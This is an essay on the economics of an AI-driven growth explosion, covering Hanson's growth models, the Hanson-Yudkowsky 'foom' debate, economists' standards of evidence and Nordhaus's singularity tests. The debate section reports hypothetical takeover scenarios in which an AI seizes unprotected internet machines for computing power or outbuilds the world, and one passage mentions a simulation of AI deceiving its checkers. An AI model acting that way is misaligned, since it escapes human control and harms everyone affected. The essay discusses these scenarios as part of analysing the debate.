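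The two-week figure is much less certain than its narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks implies. The sum of four exponentials fits almost as well and allows a doubling time of up to four years. In his paper on machine intelligence, Hanson cites the 1998 work on growth modes for a doubling time of one to two years, beginning around 2025. Nothing like that had happened by late 2026. In another version of the abstract, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

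Hanson tested his models by withholding all the data after 1900 and using each one to forecast the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold, but the preferred fit, which produced the two-week figure, predicted only 22-fold because it put the arrival of industry about forty years too late. The preferred fit has also overestimated growth since then. Its fitted numbers imply world growth of about 5.5% a year in 2020, rising toward about 11%, whereas actual growth since 2000 has mostly been between 3% and 4%.

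By 2008 Hanson was using the 15-year doubling time for industry. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he put the two past speed-ups at 250-fold and 60-fold and forecast that after the next one the economy would double every week to month. His arithmetic seems to be off, since dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The article opens with a prediction of a change "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson called this a bit too bold and said his last draft had claimed only that such a change "may" come.

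It is also unclear whether economic history consists of distinct growth modes. Hanson compared his fits with a single hyperbola, which had an average error of 10%, but a hyperbola has fewer parameters, so it should be expected to fit worse. A commenter on the essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* complained that hardly anyone tests quality of fit systematically, and named Hanson's paper among the examples. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* leaves open whether modern growth came from a new mode or from continuous acceleration. Another speed-up is conceivable under either account, but neither gives a reason to expect a doubling time of two weeks in particular.

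### Machines that raise wages and then lower them

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson proposed that machines that can do the work of people could cause the next jump in growth rates. The pattern in past growth rates does not explain what would cause it.

A machine that takes over a job substitutes for the person who did it, but it also complements workers in other jobs, because cheaper or better work at one stage of production makes the remaining stages more valuable. Cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands and raised that of machinists and designers. So far the complementary effect has mostly been larger, and wages have risen.

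Hanson put both effects into a standard growth model:

Y = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ

Y is output, A is general technology, K is ordinary capital and M is ordinary computers. L is labour, done by people or by machines intelligent enough to replace them. Each exponent measures how much production depends on the corresponding input. Technology improves at a fixed rate, and the price of computers halves every two years whatever else happens.

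In Hanson's model, machines that could replace a worker at first cost too much for anyone to build, and wages rise in step with output per person, as they do now. Once such a machine is worth its price, no employer needs to pay a person more than the machine would cost, so wages fall with the price of computers, halving every two years. They may fall below what a person needs to live on. People can still get richer on average if they own a constant share of the capital, but no longer by working.

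With Hanson's numbers (technology improving by 1% a year, population growing by 1.5% and β = 0.5), steady growth of output is

growth = (1% + α × 1.5% + γ × 34.7%) ÷ (0.5 − γ)

where 34.7% is the continuous rate at which a price falls if it halves every two years. Before machines replace labour, α is 0.25 and γ is 0.02, so growth is 4.3% and output doubles in 16 years. Afterwards, labour is just another use for computers. The 0.25 moves from α to γ, growth rises to 45%, and output doubles in 18 months.

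In that calculation, the numerator becomes five times as large because a quarter of production comes to depend on an input that keeps getting cheaper instead of on a slowly growing population. The denominator halves because the economy can now use its output to make more workers. None of this requires AI to improve AI, and Hanson pointed out in the IEEE Spectrum article that his forecast does not depend on how fast machines get smarter. It does depend on computers getting cheaper, and if their price fell at only 10% a year, the same formula would give growth of about 16%.

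In one variation of Hanson's model, customers insist on human beings for some services, so α falls to 0.05 instead of zero. Output then doubles in 27 months, and wages keep rising. In another variation, computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. The change can still be quick. In one example, machines go from 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

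In the most dramatic version, technology and computers improve with experience, and moving one percentage point from α to γ is enough to make growth accelerate without limit. Hanson did not rely on this result. He used fixed rates of progress in his main model to avoid suspicion that he had built in the conclusion, and a model so sensitive to one percentage point is hard to trust anyway. His main model still favors fast growth in other ways, since it ignores wear and tear and assumes that new machines can be used at once.

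### The debate of 2008

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on Overcoming Bias, where both were then writing. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden local takeoff. Yudkowsky thought that at some point one AI system would probably become far more intelligent than anything else in the world within weeks or even hours, and be able to develop technology that would take people decades.

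Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its effects would be almost unprecedented. Yudkowsky observed that most critics objected to the speed he predicted, whereas Hanson objected to the idea that the intelligence explosion would happen in one place.

#### Past cases or mechanism

Hanson wanted to use concepts that economists had already tested. He argued that it is easy to invent a theory that explains a distant, unfamiliar event, so a new theory should first succeed in explaining familiar ones. Growth economics had passed that test over decades, unlike Yudkowsky's theory of "optimization", which ranks events by how much they improve the process that produces improvements.

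Yudkowsky accepted this approach for problems that resemble earlier ones. He objected to using it for AI, arguing that a pattern gives little guidance once its cause has changed, and he later made the same objection about Moore's law. In such cases, he thought, one can only reason about the new cause and draw rough conclusions. For example, faster-thinking engineers should speed up technology, but nobody can say by how much.

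Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He reasoned that if improvements to the process of improvement matter most, growth should have jumped most with human culture and less with writing and science. The data show jumps of similar size for the first humans, farming and industry, and writing can hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for crops. Yudkowsky answered that his theory was about the speed of discovery, which may take a long time to show up in population or output. That is reasonable, but as Hanson pointed out, it leaves the theory with very little evidence.

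Yudkowsky then applied the same standard to Hanson's model of machine intelligence, in which machine workers get cheaper but never think faster than people. He argued that a hundred times as many researchers are less useful than the same researchers working a hundred times as fast, because some work has to be done in sequence. Whoever owns the faster computers can use them to run either more researchers or faster ones, so the gain must be at least as large as from speed alone. Hanson replied that the simplest economic models combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into one quantity of labour, but he allowed that it would be reasonable to treat research differently. This was a significant concession, because research is the part of the economy on which Good's argument depends.

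#### One system against the world economy

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, keep everything secret and finally take over the world. He wrote that the potential gains are so large that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor, so he asked what could show that the company had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

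Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart's tools bizarre, because those tools never changed the brains of the people who used them. He preferred to compare AI with the first living things, or with humans, whose rise did not benefit chimpanzees.

The question is which earlier transition AI would resemble. The first form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals, and humans displaced other apes. Farming and industry also began in a few places, but other people could copy them, so the gains spread more widely. Hanson thought information had become steadily easier to copy, so he expected a worldwide jump unless the barriers to sharing between AI systems turned out to be more like the barrier between humans and chimpanzees.

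Yudkowsky thought improvements would stay inside the AI system that made them. AI researchers in 2008 seldom reused what another team's program had learned, because each program stored its knowledge in its own way. Even if AI systems did learn to trade, he thought people would be left out, like "a country that no one can invest in", because nobody can install better software in a human brain.

They also disagreed about how much a highly intelligent machine would need from the outside world. Yudkowsky imagined an AI ordering custom proteins by post and using them to build microscopic factories. Hanson doubted that a week-old AI could use a few deliveries of protein to build an industry more powerful than everyone else's combined. Yudkowsky answered that living cells already contain general-purpose factories that copy themselves. His scenario therefore needs an AI that can both outthink the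 world and avoid the usual delays in building things, and the second ability is a separate assumption that does not follow from recursive self-improvement.

#### A few insights or a mass of content

Hanson thought intelligence depends on a mass of detailed knowledge, more than anyone could accumulate alone. If it depended instead on a few deep insights, a small team might find the last one and get far ahead of everyone else. He compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got a great many details right. Nobody expects one architect to discover a theory of cities and build a town that conquers the rest. He was interested in Cyc, a project that had spent more than two decades entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand, and he called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence.

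Yudkowsky thought Cyc would be harmless even on a computer the size of the Moon. He argued that facts are useless without the hidden machinery that lets a brain learn and use them, and that a good architecture would acquire its own content, much as a child does. Hanson answered that babies are born with much information about what to pay attention to, and that adults tell them the rest.

Large language models have since made both positions look partly right. They are general learning systems trained on raw text, with no hand-entered common sense, which is close to what Hanson dismissed. But that text contains an enormous amount of human knowledge, and Hanson had said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of "the vast human content heritage". Yudkowsky had expected that builders would do much better if they understood intelligence first, but the people who built these models did so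 without that understanding.

#### What recursion adds

Yudkowsky explained recursion using a bond that pays $10 a year. An investor who spends the interest gets the same $10 every year, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gets compound growth. He argued that human knowledge has grown roughly exponentially without improving the brains that produce it, and that if it did improve them, it should grow faster than exponentially.

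Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve itself either to stop improving almost at once or to improve explosively. He thought both outcomes were more natural than steady progress, which would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". He admitted that existing self-improving programs had all stopped. Eurisko, an early AI program that could rewrite its own rules of thumb, made a few improvements to itself and then ran out of them.

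Hanson compared this to a business plan whose author finds that half of all possible models of demand lead to billions in profit. Very few real investments earn that much, however many models predict it. Growth theory is also full of feedback loops. A larger population produces more inventors, and cheaper transport creates larger markets, which pay for better transport. Most of these loops speed up growth for a while and then run into limits. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google do exist, so some steep forecasts come true, and that no earlier loop had changed the mind doing the work.

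The equations in the last section don't fully support either of them. When AI does its own research, growth is exactly exponential only if β equals 1, so Yudkowsky was right that it would be a coincidence. But there is a wide range between exponential growth and a standstill. If β is 1.5, for example, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress never stops. Yudkowsky's argument was stronger when he restated it in terms of speed, saying that machines that think much faster than people are unlikely to improve at a pace people find comfortable. Even this assumes that the AI seldom has to wait for experiments, new chips or long training runs.

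Yudkowsky also made an argument that requires very little recursive self-improvement. An AI that was improving slowly might suddenly gain far more computing power, by renting it or by taking over badly protected machines on the internet. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, only that one system would have made such a large jump.

### What they made of later events

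Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson was not persuaded, and when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought similar ideas to a wider public in 2014, he responded with a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom".

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2017 in "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate", a post listed in the Alignment Forum's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without the knowledge people had built up over centuries, and beat earlier versions that had studied human games. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise it without learning anything about the world, which is not true of most work.

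Yudkowsky later wrote that AI in the 2010s had advanced and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued it would in his debate with Hanson. That seems fair on speed, but the way it happened fits his forecast less well. In 2008 he had described a path on which an AI is bad at modifying itself and programmers push it all the way up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. Progress into the early 2020s looked much like that path. Several companies also reached similar abilities at about the same time with similar designs, as Hanson's account of shared standards would suggest. But Hanson was wrong about the route, since he had guessed that engineers would copy human brains into computers before anyone managed to program a comparable mind.

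Hanson does not seem to have changed his mind about the danger. In 2024 he debated the AI-risk commentator Liron Shapira. *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* (Liron, 2024) puts Hanson's probability of an AI catastrophe below 1% and Shapira's at around 50%. The debate again covered long-run trends in economic growth. The central disagreement of 2008 is about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI, which nothing before the mid-2020s could have tested.

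### How far economists took up the work

Some economists knew about Hanson's research, and he thanked Bryan Caplan, Tyler Cowen, Mark Crain and DeLong for comments on his growth modes paper. But the 2013 book of the debate still lists both papers as unpublished manuscripts. Hanson announced the second on the Extropians mailing list, a group of enthusiasts for radical future technology (*Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, 1998), and the popular version appeared in a magazine for engineers. An economist who read only the discipline's journals could easily have missed all of it.

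The responses that did come were mostly on blogs. When the magazine article appeared, the economics website Econlib (2008) quoted Hanson's forecast of weekly or monthly doubling. When the debate came out as a book, an Econlib blogger agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would arrive gradually and in many places at once, but was surprised that he found it plausible at all. A writer at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, was more receptive and credited Hanson with much of their knowledge of the economics of human-level AI.

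The paper on growth modes found most of its readers among people concerned with AI risk. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), acknowledges Hanson's influence and describes him as the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long span. Two decades after Hanson wrote the growth-modes paper, Cold Takes called it the main attempt its author knew of to ask whether another mode might follow. Hanson's machine-intelligence paper eventually fared better with academics, whose writing on AI and growth in the 2020s recounts its results. It used ordinary growth theory but assumed that computers would one day replace most workers, an unusual premise that few economists at the time wanted to start from.

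## What economists accepted as evidence

Most economists ignored Hanson's argument even though he used standard growth theory, partly because of what the discipline counts as a serious argument. Economists want a formal model with numbers that come from data. They expect to find it in a recognised journal or working-paper series, and they distrust forecasts that go far beyond anything yet observed. No professional body wrote down these standards for claims about AI, so the evidence for them is what economists and their critics said when the subject came up. How much each standard contributed to the neglect has to be inferred.

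### Cowen's demand for a model

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made the bluntest demand for a model, on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, repeated the programme's summary that people who think AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, quotes the interview, in which Cowen said he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end and concluded that, after about twenty years of discussion, "there isn't a single model done". With COVID and climate change, he said, anyone can look at the models, decide whether to like them and see how they do against data. He invited people worried about AI to "join the discourse of science".

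Cowen was asking about extinction, not growth. Models of an AI-driven takeoff in growth already existed, including Hanson's from 2001 and more recent work by Tom Davidson, and some readers asked whether Cowen had heard of them. If he meant to include those models, he was wrong. The forum replies show that he was closer to the truth about the whole path from better AI to human extinction. One reader suggested a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which splits the danger into a chain of steps and multiplies their probabilities, but doubted that Cowen would like it. Those probabilities are one person's judgments, so there is little to test against data. Another reader had built a small simulation in which AI systems first become better aligned with human aims, then rapidly worse once they can deceive people faster than people can check them. That reader sent it to Cowen, and the two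 agreed that it was not evidence.

Another reader rejected the demand for a model as "pretense of knowledge", economist Friedrich Hayek's phrase for false precision in economics. Nobody knows which technical path AI will take, the reader argued, so a model would only make guesses look precise. Others pointed out that physicists can model nuclear fission, but nobody has an equation for whether a government will decide to build a bomb. These are good reasons not to expect one model to cover everything from better software to human extinction. But the feedback loop in AI research involves only a few quantities, and growth theory already had equations for it, so the case against modeling that loop is weaker.

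Having a model did not settle the matter either. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later put it to Cowen that Charles Jones's growth model produces explosive growth if population increases enough. "I don't agree", Cowen answered, and called it "far too much a one-factor model". He said the world's effective population had already grown a great deal while many fields became less innovative, so the quality of the best people and institutions must matter more than numbers. This is consistent with his 2023 remark that nobody was obliged to like a given model, but the objection is serious for anyone who hopes to persuade economists with equations, because adding millions of AI researchers to a model shows very little if the number of researchers is the wrong variable.

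### Where an argument had to appear

Thorstad stated the rule about publication in an online discussion of his paper. A critic had argued that standard growth models predict ever-faster growth if AI can do most work and output can buy more AI workers, even when ideas get harder to find. Thorstad replied that leading economists were already discussing an economic singularity, though generally as a fringe view, and he was happy to leave the discussion to them. He said that if the critic's institute wanted to take part, it should publish in a leading economics journal and present its work at reputable departments, which would probably mean hiring people with doctorates in economics. Otherwise, he said, it should defer to the existing literature, which was sceptical.

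Thorstad is a philosopher describing economics from the outside, but few economists would find his description strange. Referees catch mistakes, and an institute that believes its own conclusions has an interest in finding them. The advice to defer is harder to accept, because it assumes that economists had examined the claim, and few had.

AI-risk writers were also partly responsible for their absence from the journals. Another participant in that discussion knew of several people who had considered taking the case for explosive growth to economists, but knew of none who had done so. The participant had argued against trying, saying that economists would probably dismiss the premise as crazy and would have little to teach anyone who accepted it. An economist would have been wrong to infer from the lack of submissions that the case was too weak to submit.

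Economists routinely discuss working papers years before a journal prints them, provided they come from a known author or series, but they less readily accept online essays. When Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, reviewed the main books on the economics of AI for the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2026, he wanted to include *Situational Awareness*, a long online essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. On the podcast Justified Posteriors, Bryan said that including it "took a little persuading", partly because it is not a book. He gives its first chapter to all his students because he thinks it explains the last few years of AI better than anything economists have written.

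### Forecasts beyond experience

Nordhaus put his warning about science fiction ahead of his growth model and his tests against data, which suggests that he expected many economists to reject the subject before they reached the equations.

Thorstad states the underlying principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means improbable before considering the evidence for the claim. The principle therefore has force only for people who already think an intelligence explosion unlikely, so it matters why they think so. Bryan's reason is the history of technology. He does not expect a fast takeoff because regulation, bottlenecks in production and slow-moving organisations have held back "every technology ever". This large sample is good evidence about how quickly firms and governments adopt new tools, but much weaker evidence about how quickly AI could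 improve itself, since no technology in the sample did research.

Recent experience may also be a poor guide. In a 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, Cowen wrote that nearly everyone alive has lived in a bubble "outside of history", with no truly radical technological change. He did not think this would last, and he later signed a statement, discussed on a Cato Institute podcast, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. So he could reject an argument because it had no model and still agree that the past was a bad basis for forecasting.

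### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) shows most clearly what economists accept as evidence. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, multiplies a few published numbers to estimate how much AI will raise total factor productivity within ten years. He circulated the paper in April 2024, and the journal *Economic Policy* published it in 2025.

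He can do this because of Hulten's theorem, named after Charles Hulten. Suppose an economy spends 5% of its income on some task, and a new tool makes that task 10% cheaper. The economy can now do the same work with 0.5% fewer resources and use the savings elsewhere, so output rises by about 0.5%. The gain equals the task's share of GDP times the cost saving. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the task fits in with the rest of production, because in competitive markets its price already reflects its value.

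The theorem is exact only for small changes, because a large improvement changes the shares. In the earlier example of machines and labour, holding the shares fixed would overstate the gain when σ is below 1 and understate it when σ is above 1. The error is negligible for a modest improvement in a few tasks.

Acemoglu's inputs all come from other people's studies:

- **Tasks exposed to AI: 20%.** This is the share, by value, of tasks that a large language model could make significantly faster.
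- **Exposed tasks for which AI is profitable: 23%.** The figure comes from a study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, at the costs of the time.
- **Saving in labour costs: 27%.** This is the average of a 40% gain in an experiment with professional writing and a 14% gain among customer-service workers.
- **Labour's share of the cost of those tasks: 57%.** The rest goes to capital, on which AI saves nothing in this calculation.

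Multiplying the first two figures gives 4.6% of the economy's tasks. The other two give a total cost saving of 15.4% on each of those tasks. Multiplying these two results gives 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07% a year.

Some versions of the paper give 0.66% instead. Acemoglu used that lower figure in an article for Fortune (2024), with an average saving of about 14%. He thought both estimates of the gain might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In much other work, the right answer depends on context and there is no clear measure of success to learn from. Allowing for this lowered the estimated ten-year gain to less than 0.55% in one version and less than 0.53% in another.

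Acemoglu's result is so small that readers can easily mistake it for an annual figure. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warned that he meant 0.71% over the whole decade, not 0.71 percentage points a year, which Cowen would have found plausible.

### The same formula with other inputs

Philippe Aghion, a French growth theorist, and Simon Bunel, an economist at the Bank of France, replied within two months. In *AI and Growth* (2024), they kept the formula but interpreted the literature differently.

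| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, lowest | Preferred | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 18.5% | 60% | 68% |
| Of these, profitable | 23% | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Labour-cost saving | 27% | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour share | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

Their preferred estimate is almost ten times Acemoglu's. Exposure accounts for the largest part of the gap, a factor of three. They took 60% from a study that rates occupations by the abilities they require, not by their individual tasks, and assumed that the share of tasks is close to the share of GDP. This is their least secure change. They have a better case on profitability. Acemoglu's 23% implies that using AI will get no cheaper for ten years, while the cost of computing had been falling by about 22% a year.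 At that rate, the study of computer vision itself projects that about half of the exposed tasks will be worth automating within a decade. The remaining difference is mostly about whether to count one experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster, which Acemoglu left out because the task was so narrow.

Aghion and Bunel also used a simpler method, comparing AI with earlier technologies. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when electricity spread through industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the digital boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI has a similar effect, it should raise annual growth by between 0.8 and 1.3 points. This is a useful check, but it assumes that AI will be no more important than electricity, which is the point in dispute.

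Forecasts made with Acemoglu's formula can seem to confirm one another more independently than they do, because some share inputs. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the inputs behind fourteen forecasts. The 23% from the computer-vision study is used again in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast for Europe and in one for the United States from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Those two forecasts and Acemoglu's all put the gains at 0.2 percentage points a year or less. The 23% comes from data in a respectable study, but it may still be a poor measure of what the formula needs.

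### What near-term accounting leaves out

Economists' caution protected them from bad forecasts such as Kurzweil's and Hanson's. Bryan recalls a meeting at an AI laboratory where computer scientists asked economists how much AI would add to productivity growth up to 2030. The economists agreed with them about the technology but said it would add 1% a year at most. Bryan told Justified Posteriors in 2026 that the economists had been right so far.

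The same accounting is poorly suited to judging an intelligence explosion because Acemoglu's formula has no term for research. If AI makes AI researchers more productive, the improved systems should keep raising the exposed share, the profitable share and the cost saving, but the formula treats each as a fixed number. His broader framework allows AI to improve machines at work they already do and to create new tasks, but the estimate counts neither.

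Because the formula cannot produce growth of 20% or 30% a year with any inputs, its results are not evidence against explosive growth. Even if AI could do every task in the economy, every firm found it profitable to use, and labour costs fell to zero, the formula would give a gain of 57% over ten years, or less than 5% a year. Hulten's theorem is unreliable for a change that large, and Acemoglu did not use it for one.

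Some economists who use the method acknowledge this. According to Cunningham, the IMF economists looked only five years ahead because the framework does not capture transformation over longer periods. Aghion and Bunel note that AI may also automate the production of ideas, which could raise growth permanently, whereas the gains they estimate stop once firms have finished adopting AI. They leave this effect out because it is hard to quantify, and suggest that their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. Aghion had earlier helped build a formal model of this process, but he had no data to estimate its size. When a calculation includes only measured quantities, an effect that nobody can yet measure counts as zero, and readers who remember only the total will not know that it was left out.

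Data can also go out of date when the technology changes quickly. The experiments behind the 27% saving tested systems available by 2023. In *Fortune*, Acemoglu argued that doctors would need far more reliable AI than language models that write "Shakespearean sonnets". Bryan, who has written test questions for one of the large laboratories, said in 2026 that he was running out of questions the systems could not answer. He said of papers that measure how much today's AI helps with a ten-minute task, "Nobody's reading that paper in five years". He considers AI's effect on science, including on AI research itself, "the whole game", and he wants economists to measure what limits research in particular fields. Such measurements would meet the discipline's standards of evidence and address the more important question of how AI affects science.

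Dropping the standards would not have helped. Cunningham's list also includes two models in which AI can eventually do all work, which produce growth of 18% and 30% a year. The 30% model's lead author says he does not expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years. A formal model makes clear which assumptions lead to an explosion but can't show that they are true, so it is fair for economists to ask for data on them.

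### What AI researchers believed in 2009

For much of the period, an economist who doubted the discipline's competence on this subject would have found the people who built AI systems skeptical too. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future. The panel worked by email and telephone for several months and met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) report "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The group also suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were.

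The interim report gives the panel's conclusion but hardly any of its reasoning. It contains no estimate of how fast AI research was getting harder and no model of self-improvement. Some panelists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its different kinds, which suggests that the group had rejected an idea it had not yet clearly defined. The panelists also had in mind the recent pace of progress, which AI scientists at the time openly called disappointing.

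Selman, who had co-chaired the panel, recalls in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that its members had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years on, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. This progress came from neural networks, a technique whose core ideas dated from the 1980s and which many researchers had abandoned. Selman adds that the field had not predicted it. The panel's members knew the technology well but could not foresee its next five years. An economist had a reasonable excuse for deferring to them in 2009, but a much weaker one by the middle of the next decade.

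## Tests for a singularity in economic data

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2018, treated the singularity as an ordinary question in growth economics. He modeled growth that accelerates without limit, worked out which statistics should change as a singularity approaches, and looked for those changes in American data. He circulated a draft in 2015, revised it in January 2017 and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021, concluding each time that a singularity was not near. In 2023, three other economists looked for an earlier signal in interest rates, which should rise as soon as investors expect explosive growth.

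### When cheap computing speeds up an economy

Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, but economic growth did not speed up. In his model, cheaper computing raises growth only if σ is above 1, meaning that consumers or producers readily switch from other things to information. He separates switching by consumers (the demand side) from switching by producers (the supply side) because only the latter can make growth rise without limit.

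On the demand side, he started from William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that productivity hardly improves in some industries, such as the performing arts, so their products keep getting more expensive compared with everything else. If people keep buying them, these industries take up a growing share of spending and pull down average growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus looked for the opposite, "cost euphoria", in which people respond to falling prices by spending a larger share of their money on whatever is improving fastest.

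If computers get 10% cheaper each year relative to other goods, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is 1.25, spending on computers rises relative to other spending by (1.25 − 1) × 10% = 2.5% a year. Computers made up about 2.0% of consumption in 2000, so their share would reach 2.6% after a decade, which is almost exactly what happened. This would barely affect growth, raising it from 1.20% to 1.26% a year for total consumption. At that pace, computers would need more than 150 years to reach half of all spending. Even if people ended up buying nothing else, consumption would grow only as fast as productivity in making computers.

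Nordhaus checked 89 categories of American consumer spending, using data that start in 1929. Over the whole period, the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which fits cost disease rather than euphoria. In 1990–2013 they tended to gain share, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Information goods show no common pattern. Between 1990 and 2012, internet access got 5% cheaper each year and its share of spending grew by 25% a year, while video equipment got 11% cheaper each year and lost share. Nordhaus estimated the overall drag on growth at about 0.1% a year.

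### A growth rate that keeps rising

On the supply side, Nordhaus used a standard growth model in which all technical progress improves capital:

Y = F(A × K, L)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the quality of capital, so A × K measures how much the machines can do and not just how many there are. The growth rate of output is then

growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

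where α is the share of income that goes to capital in a competitive economy. If σ is below 1, α shrinks towards zero as capital improves, and output eventually grows no faster than labour. If σ is exactly 1, α never changes and growth settles at a constant rate. If σ is above 1, α rises towards 1, and the economy comes to consist almost entirely of machines making machines.

At that stage output is nearly proportional to A × K. People invest a fixed fraction of output in new capital, so the growth rate of K depends on output per unit of capital, which is proportional to A. If A improves by 10% a year, the growth rate of K rises by about a tenth each year, for example from 20% to 22% to 24.2%. It rises without limit, as in Ord's equation dA/dt = A log A, but output stays finite at every date.

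Nordhaus found this so surprising that he ran a simulation to check that it was neither a mistake nor "a possibility for distant millennia". He held labour constant, improved capital by 10% a year and set σ at 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income passes 80%. Wages also rise, by 200% a year in year 80, although the workers' share of income falls towards zero.

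The wait is long because σ is only slightly above 1. With σ at 1.25, doubling the effective capital per worker raises capital's income relative to labour's by 15%. If capital starts with a third of all income, its share reaches 80% only after effective capital per worker has grown about 33,000-fold. Quality improvements of 10% a year would take 109 years to produce that growth on their own, though the growing number of machines shortens the wait.

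Nordhaus did not think physical limits would rule this out. A desktop computer uses about ten trillion times less energy per calculation than ENIAC, a 1940s computer, so output can in theory grow without a matching rise in resource use.

### Six signs in American data

If the American economy were heading for such an acceleration, several statistics should already be moving in particular directions. The 2017 revision reports on six of them.

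| Indicator | Expected before a singularity | American data | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour | Above 1 | Estimates from 0.48 to 1.27 | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth | Rising | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
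| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Fell by 0.5% a year in 1960–90, 1.2% in 1990–2000 and 0.2% in 2000–12 | Negative | None |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990, 10.1% in 2012 | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Unmeasured progress in computing, showing up as productivity growth in other industries | Rising | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative | None |

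The value of σ matters most in the model but is the hardest to estimate from the data. Assuming that technology improves capital and labour equally, Nordhaus gets 1.08 for 1948–2014. If he allows for a steady bias towards one of them, the estimate drops to 0.66. Growth would eventually explode with a σ of 1.08 and stagnate with 0.66, so the model's prediction depends on an assumption about technology that cannot be settled from the data. For information capital alone, he finds that σ has mostly been above 1 since 1929, but for computers it was only 0.6 in 2000–15.

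Capital's share of income has risen as the model requires, though possibly for other reasons. The figure includes rent from housing and the income of the self-employed, and it would also rise if large firms gained the power to charge higher prices. Nordhaus admits that economists don't understand the rise well. His date of 2100 comes from extending the recent trend of 0.47 percentage points a year in a straight line. In his own model, however, the share should be rising by about 0.8 points a year when it reaches 80%, so the date is probably too late.

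The ratio of capital to output is a fragile test because it depends on how well statisticians measure quality. When output growth reaches 20% a year in the simulation, effective capital is growing by 25% but the number of machines by only 15%. The ratio therefore rises if quality is measured correctly and falls if machines are simply counted. Nordhaus used official figures that correct for quality, but he learned from the Bureau of Labor Statistics that it made no explicit quality adjustment for mobile phones.

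Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, thought that such gaps were hiding an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus had a good answer for the information technology that businesses buy, which he put at 77% of the total. If statisticians underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, the gain should still appear as higher productivity in airlines, and he found no general acceleration of that kind.

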